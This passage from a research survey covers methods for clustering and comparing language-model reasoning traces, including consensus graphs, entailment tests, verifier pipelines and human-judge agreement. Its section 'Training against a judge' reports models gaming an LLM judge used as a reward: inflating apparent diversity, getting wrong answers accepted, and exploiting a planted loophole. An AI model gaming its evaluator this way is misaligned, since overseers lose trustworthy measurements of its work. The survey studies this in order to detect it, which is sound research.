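Traces on a single question are especially vulnerable to this because their claims share so much vocabulary. "The number has 19 binary digits" and "the number has 20 binary digits" differ only in the word the traces disagree about. Clustering by embedding alone is therefore most likely to fail where the traces disagree. When *Reasoning Consensus* left out the judge, the program merged calculations that had similar wording but different numbers, and accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%, below the 68.9% of a plain vote.

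Two claims can also be counted as the same only if each entails the other, the test Kuhn and colleagues applied to answers. Contradictory claims fail this test in both directions. The test also separates a strong claim from a weaker one that it entails. For example, "the number is divisible by 6" entails "the number is even", but the reverse doesn't hold. A one-way test could merge them and attribute divisibility by 6 to a trace that states only that the number is even.

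Entailment here means what a reader would infer from a sentence, as estimated by a model trained on labelled pairs of sentences. A test of strict logical entailment would merge all the correct claims in a calculation, because every provable statement follows from every other given the axioms of arithmetic.

The two-way test tends to separate statements that agree, which is the opposite of embeddings' weakness. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), a model answered a question about the capital of Australia several times. Nearly every answer was Canberra, but some added invented details about its region or history. A short answer does not entail those details, so the test put the answers in separate groups, and the measured uncertainty was close to its maximum. Hoche and colleagues found that entailment models gave an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers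 with very different lengths.

Errors are less severe on short answers in general. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) had Claude 4.5 check the groups for 100 questions and reports 94% accuracy. Most of the errors were false splits. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a small entailment model and found that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. McCabe and colleagues compared two-way entailment and embedding distance with human groupings, and entailment did better on questions where the answers had more than one meaning.

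These checks all used answers to factual questions. A claim from the middle of a trace may be harder to compare, because it can depend on a quantity the trace defined earlier. But extracting single claims first should remove much of the additional detail that causes false splits. Researchers solved the Canberra problem in a similar way, by extracting a brief answer from each response and then comparing those answers.

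### Support counts and competing justifications

The merged graph in *Reasoning Consensus* also records how many traces state each claim. Dividing this by the total number of traces gives the claim's attestation, $\alpha(c)$. A fact's weight is simply its attestation. The weight of any other claim also depends on its premises:

$$W(c) = \alpha(c) \cdot \max_{h} \varphi(h), \qquad \varphi(h) = \frac{1}{|P_h|} \sum_{p \in P_h} W(p).$$

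Here $h$ ranges over the ways that traces justify the claim, $P_h$ is the set of premises for $h$, and the strength $\varphi(h)$ is the average weight of those premises. The program works from the facts to the answers and returns the answer with the largest weight.

The paper gives the example of a claim that 8 of 12 traces state, with two premise sets of strengths 0.5 and 0.3. In the base-16 problem, this could be the claim that the number has 19 binary digits, which some traces justify by converting to decimal and others by counting. Its weight is

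$$W(c) = \frac{8}{12} \times 0.5 \approx 0.33.$$

The weaker justification stays in the graph but adds nothing to the weight. That seems wasteful, since two separate justifications for a claim are usually better evidence than one.

Taking the average of the premises causes a more serious problem. Suppose that 12 traces on the base-16 problem split evenly between 19 and 20, and that all of them count digits. Every trace states the two premises about five digits and four binary digits each, so both have a weight of 1. Only the six correct traces state that the leading zero does not count, so that premise has a weight of 0.5. In the simplest graph, where each answer follows directly from these premises, the weights are

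$$W(20) = \tfrac{6}{12} \times \tfrac{1 + 1}{2} = 0.5, \qquad W(19) = \tfrac{6}{12} \times \tfrac{1 + 1 + 0.5}{3} \approx 0.42.$$

The method would choose 20, the wrong answer, because the premises behind it are all true and appear in many traces. The error is a missing premise. A support count can expose a false claim that few traces make, but it can also favour an argument that omits a necessary premise.

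### A tied vote and a rival reading

To compare two answers, the program works backward from each one, choosing the strongest set of premises for every claim until it reaches facts. This produces the best-supported argument for each answer. The researchers illustrate this with a question from SARA, a dataset about US tax law in which the task is to decide whether a statute and the facts of a case entail or contradict a statement about the case.

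The 12 traces split evenly between "entailed", the correct answer, and "contradicted". Merging their claims gave a graph of 41 nodes. Both arguments start from the same three facts, each of which appears in 10 to 12 traces. The argument for "entailed" then applies the tax bracket and calculates the tax. The argument for "contradicted" miscalculates 28% of \$33,217 (the correct value is \$9,300.76), and the incorrect result appears in only two traces. Breaking the tie at random gave "contradicted", while using the weights gave "entailed".

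The graph suggests that the models disagreed over a calculation, whereas the vote alone could suggest that they were evenly divided about the law. Only two traces share the error, which suggests a slip but cannot account for all six wrong answers. The other four traces may contain different miscalculations, which the judge would have been right to keep apart because the numbers differed. Such scattered errors are typical of slips. Those traces may also have reached "contradicted" for some unrelated reason. The case therefore shows that the best argument for the wrong answer contains a probable slip, but not that the slip caused the tie. Confirming that it was a slip would require having the same model try the calculation again.

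Another SARA question produced a different kind of disagreement, over who the taxpayer is. The statute covers nieces and nephews of the taxpayer, and the question is whether it applies to Alice and Bob. Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother, so the statute applies if Bob is the taxpayer, which is the correct reading. Four traces reached this conclusion, while eight treated Alice as the taxpayer and answered that the statute does not apply. Both arguments start from the statute and the same two facts about the family. They first differ in an intermediate conclusion, which is that Bob is Alice's uncle in one argument and that Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother in the other.

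Those two inferences are compatible, since Bob is Alice's uncle if Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother. The traces disagree about who the taxpayer is because they read the question differently, but neither claim at the fork states this. The graph shows a reader where the traces diverge but not why, and a program that looked only for contradictory claims could miss the disagreement. Both the vote and the weights gave the wrong answer here, although the minority's inference appeared in four traces and the majority's in three.

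The merged graph may also contain an argument that no model made. On a question about assigning three people to two tasks, the votes were five for A, five for B and two for C. The weights favored B, the correct answer, but no trace contained every claim in the argument for it, and two of the traces that stated one of its claims had answered A. Combining claims this way can produce a better explanation than any of the traces, but someone studying how the models reasoned would need to check whether any trace followed the whole argument.

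A related method discards minority claims on purpose. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merges the graphs from five traces, removes weakly supported links between steps, and has a model write a single new trace from the rest. The method assumes that correct steps recur across traces and flawed ones mostly do not. Each link gets a weight of at most 1 from every trace that contains it. The program averages these weights over all five traces and deletes links that score below 0.3. A link that appears in only one trace can score at most 0.2, so the program always deletes it. This may work well for removing slips from an explanation, but it also removes evidence that a model followed a different argument.

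### Accuracy, ties and readers

Across seven sets of questions in law, science, medicine, logic and story interpretation, *Reasoning Consensus* answered 69.4% correctly, compared with 69.0% for a vote over the same traces. Two methods in which models read one another's answers scored 69.5% and 70.3%. Building the graph took 4.1 times as many tokens as the vote. Over three runs on 1,619 questions, the graph corrected 110 of the vote's errors and replaced 91 correct answers with wrong ones.

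The two methods differ mainly when the vote is close:

| Lead of the top answer over the runner-up | Share of questions | Vote correct | *Reasoning Consensus* correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 5.3% | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| Less than 25 points | 13.6% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| 25 to 50 points | 16.9% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| 50 points or more, not unanimous | 40.2% | 74.3% | 74.2% |
| Unanimous | 24.0% | 87.4% | 87.4% |

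The gain on ties is about 22 answers over the three runs, slightly more than the net gain of 19 on all questions. The 95% interval for the tie gain runs from 0.4 to 16.9 percentage points, so the gain could be very small. The method rarely changes a clear majority because attestation is a share of all traces, which gives a claim made by only a minority a low starting weight.

The support counts also depend on how many ways there are to express an argument. In the FOLIO dataset, the task is to decide whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given some premises. The graph overturned 13 correct votes on this dataset, and in nine of them the correct answer was "uncertain". In one of these nine, seven traces answered "uncertain" and five answered "true". The "uncertain" conclusions were worded so differently that only three merged, while four of the "true" conclusions merged, so "true"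 won. Low support may therefore mean either that traces reject a claim or that they express it in many ways.

A claim with high support can still be false. In a medical question about a newborn, six traces contained the same wrong diagnosis of an abdominal defect. That diagnosis became part of the argument for the correct answer, even though the argument's conclusion is a different defect.

The researchers also tested whether the graphs help people understand a disagreement. Eighteen graduate students each looked at six questions: two with the graph's arguments for the competing answers, two with all 12 traces and a vote count, and two with the transcript of a debate between models. They had to identify the main point behind the majority answer and where the attempts diverged. They were right 82% of the time with the graph, 82% with the traces and 79% with the debate. They worked fastest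 with the graph, taking a median of 3.4 minutes per question, compared with 5.1 for the traces and 4.4 for the debate, and 14 of the 18 preferred it. In this small study, the graph saved readers time but did not help them find the divergence more reliably.

A graph's reliability depends on the extraction and merging. The paper reports that 95.3% of the extracted graphs were valid. The main text attributes this figure to an audit by Claude Opus 5.5, but an appendix gives the same figure for automatic checks of form, such as whether every premise exists and whether there is exactly one conclusion. A graph could pass those checks and still misreport the trace. Better evidence comes from the students, who judged that the source text fully supported 64% of the extracted claims they checked, partly supported 32% and did not support 3%.

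The students agreed with 83% of the merges and 98% of the decisions to keep claims apart. The agreement on merges matters more for studying disagreement, because a false merge can hide the claim on which two traces differ. The judge would have merged only 1.7% of the pairs that the embedding stage had kept apart, so the low threshold seems to miss few matches. Accuracy also depends on the quality of the model that extracts and merges the claims. It fell to 68.3%, slightly below the vote, when an 8-billion-parameter model did both.

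### Checking the disputed claim

Once two traces are known to disagree about a claim, someone can check which is right. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Answer Voting*, do this automatically with a method called DDRG (Disagreement-Driven Verification Guided by Reasoning Graphs). It works as follows:

1. A small model writes three traces, and the most common answer becomes the default. In a tie, the earliest answer wins.
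2. The same model turns each trace into a graph, in which every claim is an exact quotation.
3. It matches claims about the same quantity or proposition and lists the pairs that conflict.
4. A larger model, the verifier, checks up to three of these pairs. It works out the disputed fact from the question, then compares both claims with its result. It does not receive the final answers or the vote.
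5. If the verifier refutes a claim that the default answer depends on, and the claims it supports all come from traces with the same alternative answer, the small model writes one new solution. Otherwise the default stands.

One of their examples is a word problem about a beehive. In the morning 30 bees leave, and later 15 return. Another 60 leave, and then every bee still outside comes back. The question is how many return in this last period. The three traces answered 90, 15 and 75, so the default was 90.

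The first trace adds $30 + 60 = 90$, which is correct arithmetic but counts the 15 bees that had already returned. The third calculates $(30 - 15) + 60 = 75$. The verifier supported the third trace's claim, and the new solution gave 75, the right answer. Knowing where the claims conflict is more informative here than knowing there were three different answers, because it shows that the first trace mishandled an earlier event. One trace is too few to tell whether the omission was a slip or an error the model would repeat.

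The example also shows that hiding the answers from the verifier can have little effect. The disputed claim in the first trace, that 90 bees return in the last six hours, was the trace's final answer written as a sentence, so the verifier had to solve the whole problem to check it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that quoted claims may contain quantities that appear in the answers.

They tested the method on 4,868 questions in mathematics, logic and medicine. With Qwen2.5-7B generating the traces, it corrected 63 errors and introduced 29, a net gain of 34 correct answers (0.7% of the questions). With Llama3.1-8B, it corrected 38 and introduced 7, a net gain of 31 (0.6%). In 60 of Qwen's 63 corrections and 34 of Llama's 38, one of the original traces already had the right answer.

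Most of the disagreements the method found did not lead to a new answer. For Qwen, the verifier checked 3,869 pairs of claims and favoured one side in 1,241, but the small model wrote a new solution for only 173 questions. In the other cases, the verifier may have supported the default answer, or the default answer may not have relied on the refuted claim. Two traces can contradict each other on points unrelated to why their answers differ.

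Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the method on 160 questions:

| Version | Correct answers out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 116 |
| Full method | 118 |
| Without the graph | 117 |
| With the graph, but allowing repairs when the default answer does not depend on the refuted claim | 119 |

The method got one fewer question right without the graph and one more without the rule about dependence. This provides no evidence that the arrows between premises and conclusions improve accuracy, but the test is too small to prove that the graph is useless, since the three traces disagreed on only 49 of the 160 questions. The version without the graph still compared conflicting claims and used the same verifier, so those two parts may account for most of the gain.

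The verifier may be especially important because it has 30 billion parameters, while the models that wrote the traces have 7 or 8 billion. The comparison methods used only the smaller models. A useful test would be to give the larger model the whole question without the traces and count the errors it corrects.

The arrows could still help explain a disagreement, because a list of conflicting claims does not show which of them an answer depends on, and the figures for Qwen suggest that many do not matter. But the accuracy results do not establish that the extracted arrows are correct.

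The verifier can also mistake a true but incomplete claim for a refutation. In one logic problem, the task was to decide whether dried Thai chilies are a product of a certain bakery. The premises are odd: all of the bakery's products are cupcakes, all cupcakes are "bakeries", no "bakery" is spicy, all hotpots are spicy, and if the chilies are spicy or a "bakery", they are a hotpot or spicy. If the chilies were a product of the bakery, they would be both spicy and not spicy, so they are not a product of the bakery.

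Two traces answered this correctly, and the third answered "uncertain" because no premise directly links the chilies to the bakery. That is true, but the conclusion follows indirectly. The verifier favored the third trace, and the new solution replaced the correct answer with "uncertain".

### The same answer for incompatible reasons

Comparing claims can also reveal disagreement among traces that reach the same answer. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, asked six models the same questions in seven languages and compared pairs of traces that both reached the correct answer. They computed the cosine similarity between embeddings of the whole responses. As a second measure, they matched each step with the most similar step in the other trace and averaged the scores in both directions.

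The two measures often disagreed. Between 52% and 67% of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-response similarity were outside the top quarter for step similarity. Bilingual readers judged how equivalent the reasoning was in 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs. Their judgements correlated moderately with step similarity (0.37 and 0.44) and hardly at all with whole-response similarity (−0.07 and 0.03). The measures also disagreed when comparing English traces on two wordings of the same question, so translation was not the only cause.

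Traces can differ greatly without conflicting. For example, two correct proofs may share almost no steps. Sun and colleagues found that steps were less similar in pairs of traces that shared a wrong answer than in pairs that shared the right one, but most of this difference disappeared when they compared questions of similar difficulty. Their step measure also relies on embeddings, so it could match contradictory steps.

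Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, propose a measure that uses entailment instead. It takes all the traces that reached the most common answer and represents each as a sequence of claims. If $p(c \Rightarrow c')$ is the estimated probability that claim $c$ entails claim $c'$, the distance between the claims is

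$$d(c, c') = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[p(c \Rightarrow c') + p(c' \Rightarrow c)\big].$$

A program then finds the alignment of two sequences with the lowest total penalty, keeping each sequence in order. Each matched pair adds its distance to the penalty, and each unmatched claim adds 1. The distance between the traces is the total penalty divided by the length of the longer sequence. The stability of the reasoning is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of traces. Low stability combined with a unanimous answer is supposed to indicate that the traces reach the same answer for different reasons. Shukla and colleagues had not yet run their planned experiments, so there is no evidence of how well this works.

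Two pairs of hypothetical traces suggest a difficulty. In the first pair, both traces correctly answer 19 on the base-16 problem. In the second, both answer 2 on the bagel puzzle, but one assumes a sandwich cut and the other wrongly counts the gaps in C-shaped pieces as holes.

| Claim | Base-16, counting | Base-16, converting | Bagel, sandwich cut | Bagel, vertical cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are five base-16 digits | The number is 419,430 | The cut is parallel to the table | The cut is perpendicular to the table |
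| 2 | They stand for 20 binary digits | It is between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ | The pieces are rings | The pieces are C-shaped |
| 3 | The leading zero does not count | The answer is 19 | Each piece has one hole | Each piece has one hole |
| 4 | The answer is 19 | | The answer is 2 | The answer is 2 |

Suppose the entailment model gives matching claims a distance of 0 and all other pairs of claims a distance of 1. The base-16 traces share only their answer, so the distance between them is 3/4 and their stability is 0.25. The bagel traces match on their last two claims, so the distance is 2/4 and their stability is 0.5. The measure rates the incompatible bagel traces as more stable than the compatible base-16 traces because it gives contradictory claims the same distance as claims about different things.

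Entailment models usually also estimate the probability that two sentences contradict each other. Counting contradictions between claims about the same thing would separate these examples, because the bagel traces contradict each other about the cut and the shape of the pieces, while the base-16 traces do not.

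## How far the clusters can be trusted

Every method described so far will divide a set of traces into groups, even if all the traces follow the same strategy. Before using the groups to explain why answers differ, researchers need to know four things:

- whether people agree on how to group the traces
- whether the method's groups match the ones people make
- whether the groups stay much the same with another judge, another prompt or another sample of traces
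- whether the traces form distinct groups at all.

Good results on one of these checks do not guarantee good results on the others. For example, two judges that both grouped traces by notation would agree with each other but not with a mathematician who grouped them by strategy.

### Agreement between people

Lee and colleagues tested their definition of an approach on 80 pairs of correct solutions, four pairs for each of 20 problems. Two people labelled each pair as using the same approach or different ones. They agreed on 64 pairs (80%), and the researchers settled the other 16.

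Two people who labelled pairs at random would already agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The researchers had balanced the set so that half of the pairs used the same approach by their own judgement. If the annotators also chose each label about half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $(0.8 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6$.

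Agreement was also higher in algebra (91%) than in geometry or in counting and probability (67% each), which would make kappa about 0.8 in algebra and 0.3 in the other two. The percentages fit a set with 44 algebra pairs, 4 of them disputed, and 36 other pairs, 12 of them disputed. So a judge tested only on algebra could look much more reliable than it would be on geometry.

These pairs were probably easier than randomly selected pairs. The researchers removed solutions with flawed intermediate steps, and kept a problem only if one model's solutions included two pairs that clearly used the same approach and two that did not.

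Other studies report agreement ranging from near-perfect to very low. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), two of the researchers decided whether each trace mainly tried to solve a problem or concluded that it was unsolvable. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), two mathematical annotators decided whether pairs of traces shared a plan, such as the same substitution or the same way of breaking up the problem. The experts in *Learning How to Cube* had a harder task. That study trained a small model to pick the variable on which to split a logic formula into two easier ones, and to explain its choice in one to three sentences. The experts chose which of about a dozen known rules of thumb best described each explanation.

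| Study | What people had to decide | Sample | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* | Tries to solve the problem, or concludes that it is unsolvable | 100 traces | 0.96 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | Same plan or different plans | 600 pairs | 0.82 |
| Lee and colleagues | Same approach or different approaches | 80 pairs | About 0.6 |
| *Learning How to Cube* | Which of about a dozen rules of thumb is the main one | 50 traces | 0.37 |

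People agree most on labels when there are few categories and they rarely overlap. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), two of the researchers gave the same labels to 98 of 100 outputs, half of them naming someone in a profession and half of them proofs. The explanations in *Learning How to Cube* often mentioned several rules at once. The experts had to pick one rule for a trace with three different reasons for choosing a variable: it appeared in 20 clauses, it appeared both as itself and as its negation, and setting it would split the formula evenly.

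More careful labelling would not remove all of this disagreement, because someone who wants broad strategies and someone who wants narrow ones can label the same pair of traces differently and both be right. For such pairs, a method's score mostly depends on whether it divides traces as finely as the person who decided the final label.

### Agreement between judges and people

The main judge that Lee and colleagues used, GPT-5.2, matched the final human labels on 85% of pairs, or 68 of 80. It matched 62 of the 64 undisputed pairs, so it can have matched only 6 of the 16 disputed ones. Guessing would match 8 on average. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also matched 85% overall, but with different errors:

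| Judge | Undisputed pairs matched (of 64) | Disputed pairs matched (of 16) | Total (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 6 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 | 11 | 68 |

The two judges must therefore have labeled at least 10 of the 80 pairs differently, five in each column, even though their overall scores are the same. The prompt includes an instruction to merge groups when a distinction is unclear. If GPT-5.2 followed that instruction more strictly than Claude, it would have merged some pairs that the researchers eventually separated.

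Lee and colleagues describe the judge's 85% as comparable to the 80% agreement between annotators, but the 80% compares two annotators with each other, while the 85% compares the judge with the final labels. Annotators agreed on 64 of the 80 pairs. On each of the other 16, one annotator matched the final label and the other did not, so the average annotator matched it on $64 + 8 = 72$ of 80 pairs, or 90%. Comparing this 90% with the judge's 85% favours the annotators, since their own labels became final wherever they agreed, but it gives no reason to think that the judge was better than a person.

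In *Learning How to Cube*, the judge's kappa with the two experts was 0.45 and 0.48, slightly higher than the 0.37 between the experts themselves. The researchers conclude that the judge performs within the range of human disagreement. This is true but not very reassuring, because the experts disagreed so much. The judge's prompt also contained five worked examples taken from traces on which the two experts had agreed. If those examples came from the 50 test traces, the prompt included the answers for a tenth of the test.

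### Shared text and changes of wording

Embeddings and other automatic measures of text difference are cheaper than a judge, but Lee and colleagues found that they often reflect wording more than method. One reason is shared scaffolding, the text that solutions to the same problem share whatever their method. The median word overlap across the 20 problems was 61.2%. On problems with more overlap than that, two standard measures, cosine distance between embeddings and a comparison of neighbouring word pairs, were much worse at separating different approaches.

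A simple model shows how this can reverse a comparison. Suppose an embedding has three orthogonal parts, with shared text accounting for 70% of its squared length, wording for 20% and method for 10%. Two solutions with the same method but different wording then have a cosine similarity of $0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8$. Two with the same wording but different methods have a similarity of $0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9$, so clustering would group them first.

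Lee and colleagues tested this by having a model paraphrase solutions without changing the approach. The lighter paraphrases changed only local wording or notation, and the heavier ones also changed the layout or the amount of explanation. Even the lighter paraphrases pushed solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions with different approaches, and the heavier ones added little to that distance.

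They also tested whether automatic measures can rank sets of solutions by how many approaches they contain. Each comparison used two sets of the same size, usually four solutions, with one set containing one more approach than the other. All five measures usually distinguished a set with one approach from a set with two, but the measures did much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four. This pattern held when they changed the embedding model and when they switched to olympiad problems.

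Some of that decline would occur even with a good measure. Most of these measures average the distance over all pairs of solutions in a set, and four solutions make six pairs:

| Comparison | Pairs with different approaches, less varied set | Pairs with different approaches, more varied set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |
| Two approaches or three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 |
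| Three approaches or four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 |

The first comparison gives the measure four times as much to detect. The judge also supplied the labels for this test, and its mistakes on finer distinctions would make every measure look worse in the lower two rows. The paraphrases are better evidence that the measures respond to wording, because the researchers changed their wording deliberately.

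Lee and colleagues also compared single pairs of solutions, which avoids the averaging. Embeddings of whole solutions did worst for all three models that wrote the solutions. Simply comparing neighbouring words did best for two of the three, and a method that first had a language model break solutions into steps did no better.

*The Illusion of Diversity* reports a much better result for embeddings. The researchers removed the final answers, embedded the remaining text, and clustered it by average similarity. On pairs set aside for testing, the clusters had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. If the task was to detect same-strategy pairs, then 12% of the pairs the method put together used different strategies, and it separated 16% of the same-strategy pairs.

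The two results may be less contradictory than they seem. Lee and colleagues chose equal numbers of pairs with the same and different approaches, and precision depends partly on how common each type is. If 80% of the pairs in a sample shared a strategy, a method that put everything in one group would have a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1. Embeddings also did well at separating one approach from several in their tests, which may be all that many problems need. Still, the 600 labelled pairs in *The Illusion of Diversity* are a larger human check than most, and they suggest that researchers should test embeddings on their own traces before ruling them out.

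### The missing labels for wrong traces

The human labels in Lee and colleagues' study cover only correct solutions, and *The Illusion of Diversity* also measured diversity among correct traces. Explaining disagreement requires grouping wrong traces too. Orney and colleagues and *FlowBalance* both do this, but neither reports comparing the groups with human ones. A judge that matches people on 85% of pairs of correct solutions could do considerably worse when deciding whether a confused trace is a failed attempt at a familiar method or a different method.

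Embeddings can fail to separate wrong reasoning from correct reasoning. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) used short statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine. Each correct statement had three similarly worded versions, each with a different kind of flaw. The embeddings grouped every correct statement with its flawed versions, instead of grouping the correct statements together or the flawed ones by kind of flaw. This might help when clustering by strategy, since a trace with a minor error should stay with the correct traces that use the same method, but it would hide a false premise that several traces share.

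A set of labels for studying disagreement would need several kinds of pairs that Lee and colleagues left out. It could pair a correct trace with one that differs by a single slip, such as two traces on the base-16 problem that both count digits and differ only in whether they subtract the leading zero. It could also pair traces that reach the same wrong answer for different reasons, as on the bracelet problem, and traces that apply the same method to different readings of a question. People would probably agree less often on how to label these pairs, and it would be useful to measure how much less often.

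Errors in grouping distort the explanation in different ways. Suppose that half of a model's traces use a strategy that fails 50% of the time and half use one that fails 10% of the time. If a judge puts 15% of the traces from each strategy in the wrong group at random, the failure rates of the two groups become

$$0.85 \times 50\% + 0.15 \times 10\% = 44\%, \qquad 0.85 \times 10\% + 0.15 \times 50\% = 16\%.$$

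The difference shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28, so the strategies seem less important than they are. If the judge instead misplaces mainly traces with wrong answers, as it might when it can see the answers, it can create an apparent difference where none exists. An overall accuracy figure does not distinguish between these two cases.

### Another judge, prompt or sample

To compare two groupings of the same traces, researchers often use the adjusted Rand index. Let $N$ be the number of pairs of traces, $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of pairs that the first and second grouping put together, and $n_{12}$ the number that both put together. The expected value of $n_{12}$ by chance is $E = n_1 n_2 / N$, and the index is

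$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{n_{12} - E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(n_1 + n_2) - E}.$$

It is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The six solutions to the triangle problem show how strict this index is. Suppose one judge makes three groups, of four, one and one, while another puts Stewart's theorem with the bisector formula, making groups of five and one. Then $N = 15$, $n_1 = 6$, $n_2 = 10$ and $n_{12} = 6$. This gives $E = 4$ and an index of $(6 - 4)/(8 - 4) = 0.5$, compared with 1 for identical groupings, although the judges differ on where to put only one solution.

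Two judges can also score high on this index because they make the same mistakes. If both group the same summaries of the traces, a summary that misdescribes a strategy will mislead them both.

Lee and colleagues found with both of their judges that training reduced the number of approaches a small model covered, but the ranking of the four training methods depended on the judge. The method that rewards solutions for containing equations that the other solutions lack came first with GPT-5.2 as the judge and last with Claude Sonnet 5. The trained versions had close scores, and repeating the training with different random seeds changed them by about 0.1, so neither ranking is very reliable.

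The judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) has its judge label two responses as different if they share a general approach but differ meaningfully in intermediate steps crucial to the solution. A judge using the prompt from Lee and colleagues would usually merge such responses. On the base-16 problem, the finer rule could make forgetting the leading zero a separate strategy, because subtracting it is a crucial step. Counting that slip as a strategy would make strategies seem to explain more of the disagreement.

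A larger sample can also add groups. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared four models' strategies with a set that people had identified in solutions from Art of Problem Solving, an online mathematics community. On 20 problems, repeated runs kept producing new strategies, though fewer each time, and the models still fell short of the human set. A strategy missing from one sample may therefore just be rare. Losing a common strategy when clustering a fresh sample is more worrying.

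### Training against a judge

Lee and colleagues also tried using a judge's groups as a training reward. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to solve problems correctly and to vary its approach. A larger Qwen model grouped each problem's correct solutions, and in the main version every solution in a group of size $n$ earned a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Eight solutions in one group earn $8/\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ in total, while two groups of four earn 4. The model earns this larger bonus whether it has found a second approach or the judge has mistakenly split the first one.

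They then measured diversity with the Qwen judge and with GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training:

| Model | Approaches in 16 solutions, Qwen judge | Approaches in 16 solutions, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Trained only for correct answers | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Trained with the diversity bonus | 1.66 | 1.43 |

With the bonus, diversity fell by 18% according to the Qwen judge and by 38% according to GPT-5.2. Training only for correct answers also reduces diversity, so the fall alone does not show that the model exploited the judge. Better evidence is that GPT-5.2 found more approaches than Qwen in both models that had not trained against Qwen, but fewer in the one that had. With another version of the bonus, Qwen rated the model more diverse than the one trained only for correct answers (1.79 against 1.70), while GPT-5.2 rated it less diverse (1.50 against 1.79).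 The researchers tested only one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

A judge can be accurate enough for measurement and still fail as a training target, because its accuracy depends on the traces it receives. Suppose a judge wrongly splits 3% of pairs that share an approach, and these are the pairs in which one solution renames all the variables. On ordinary traces, this error hardly affects the average. But a model that is rewarded for each new group can learn to rename the variables every time, which is much easier than finding a new proof. The judge would then make the error routinely, even though its rule hasn't changed.

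Studies of judges that check answers have found the same problem. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school word problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judge accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of 12 combinations of model and judge. Judges better at telling right answers from wrong ones were usually fooled less, so a better judge helps but may not be enough.

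*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures only the increase in a judge's errors during training, to separate the errors a model learns to exploit from those the judge made at the start. The researchers gave one judge a deliberate flaw, so that it accepted any answer written outside the usual box. In one run, a model they had not primed to write such answers produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. When models did learn to exploit it, they began doing so after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A check on ordinary traces can therefore miss a rare error that could become common once training rewards it.

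Orney and colleagues, who also reward a model for the groups a judge finds, warn that their method may be vulnerable to this. Researchers who claim that such training produces more strategies need to measure them with a different judge. Those who only want to explain disagreement don't train a model against the judge, but they can make a milder version of the same mistake if they rewrite the prompt until the groups fit the answers. Lee and colleagues avoided this by developing their prompt on separate problems and keeping the 80 human-labelled pairs for the final test.

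### Traces that did not separate

*Learning How to Cube* also clustered 2,000 of its traces by their words, without a judge. The researchers first replaced the numbers so that traces would not group together just because they were about the same formula. The best silhouette score was only 0.088.

The traces mostly clustered by vocabulary. One cluster contained phrases such as "clause frequency", another "positive" and "negative forms", and a third "setting true". These clusters may be related to different rules for choosing a variable, but they did not clearly match the judge's categories.

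This negative result comes from one method applied to unusual traces, which were very short and came from many formulas. The method described traces by their words, so it couldn't recognize two phrasings of the same idea. The best score came with ten clusters, the most the researchers tried, so more clusters might have scored higher. Longer traces on a single question might also separate better.

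The study also shows why a plausible label needs checking against what the model did. The judge found that 73.5% of 388 traces justified the choice of variable by how often it appears in the formula. The chosen variable was among the most frequent tenth about 79% of the time, but a random choice was in that group 74% of the time because many variables in these formulas tie for the highest frequency. The explanations could be accurate, but the choices alone provide little evidence for them.

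### Why a high silhouette score proves little

Imagine that traces vary along a single scale, such as how much algebra they use, and are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with no gaps. Cutting the scale at the midpoint makes two groups. For a trace at position $x$ in the lower half, the average distances to its own group and to the other are

$$a(x) = 2\int_0^{1/2} |x - t|\,dt = 2x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad b(x) = \tfrac{3}{4} - x.$$

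Since $b(x)$ is never smaller than $a(x)$ in this half, the trace's silhouette score is

$$s(x) = \frac{b(x) - a(x)}{b(x)} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - 2x^2}{\tfrac{3}{4} - x}.$$

The upper half is a mirror image, so the average over all traces is

$$2\int_0^{1/2} s(x)\,dx = 2 - \tfrac{5}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.63.$$

This score is above 0.5, which usually indicates well-separated groups, even though the traces have no natural division. Assigning the traces to two groups at random would instead make both groups cover the whole scale, so $a$ and $b$ would be about equal and the score would be about 0.

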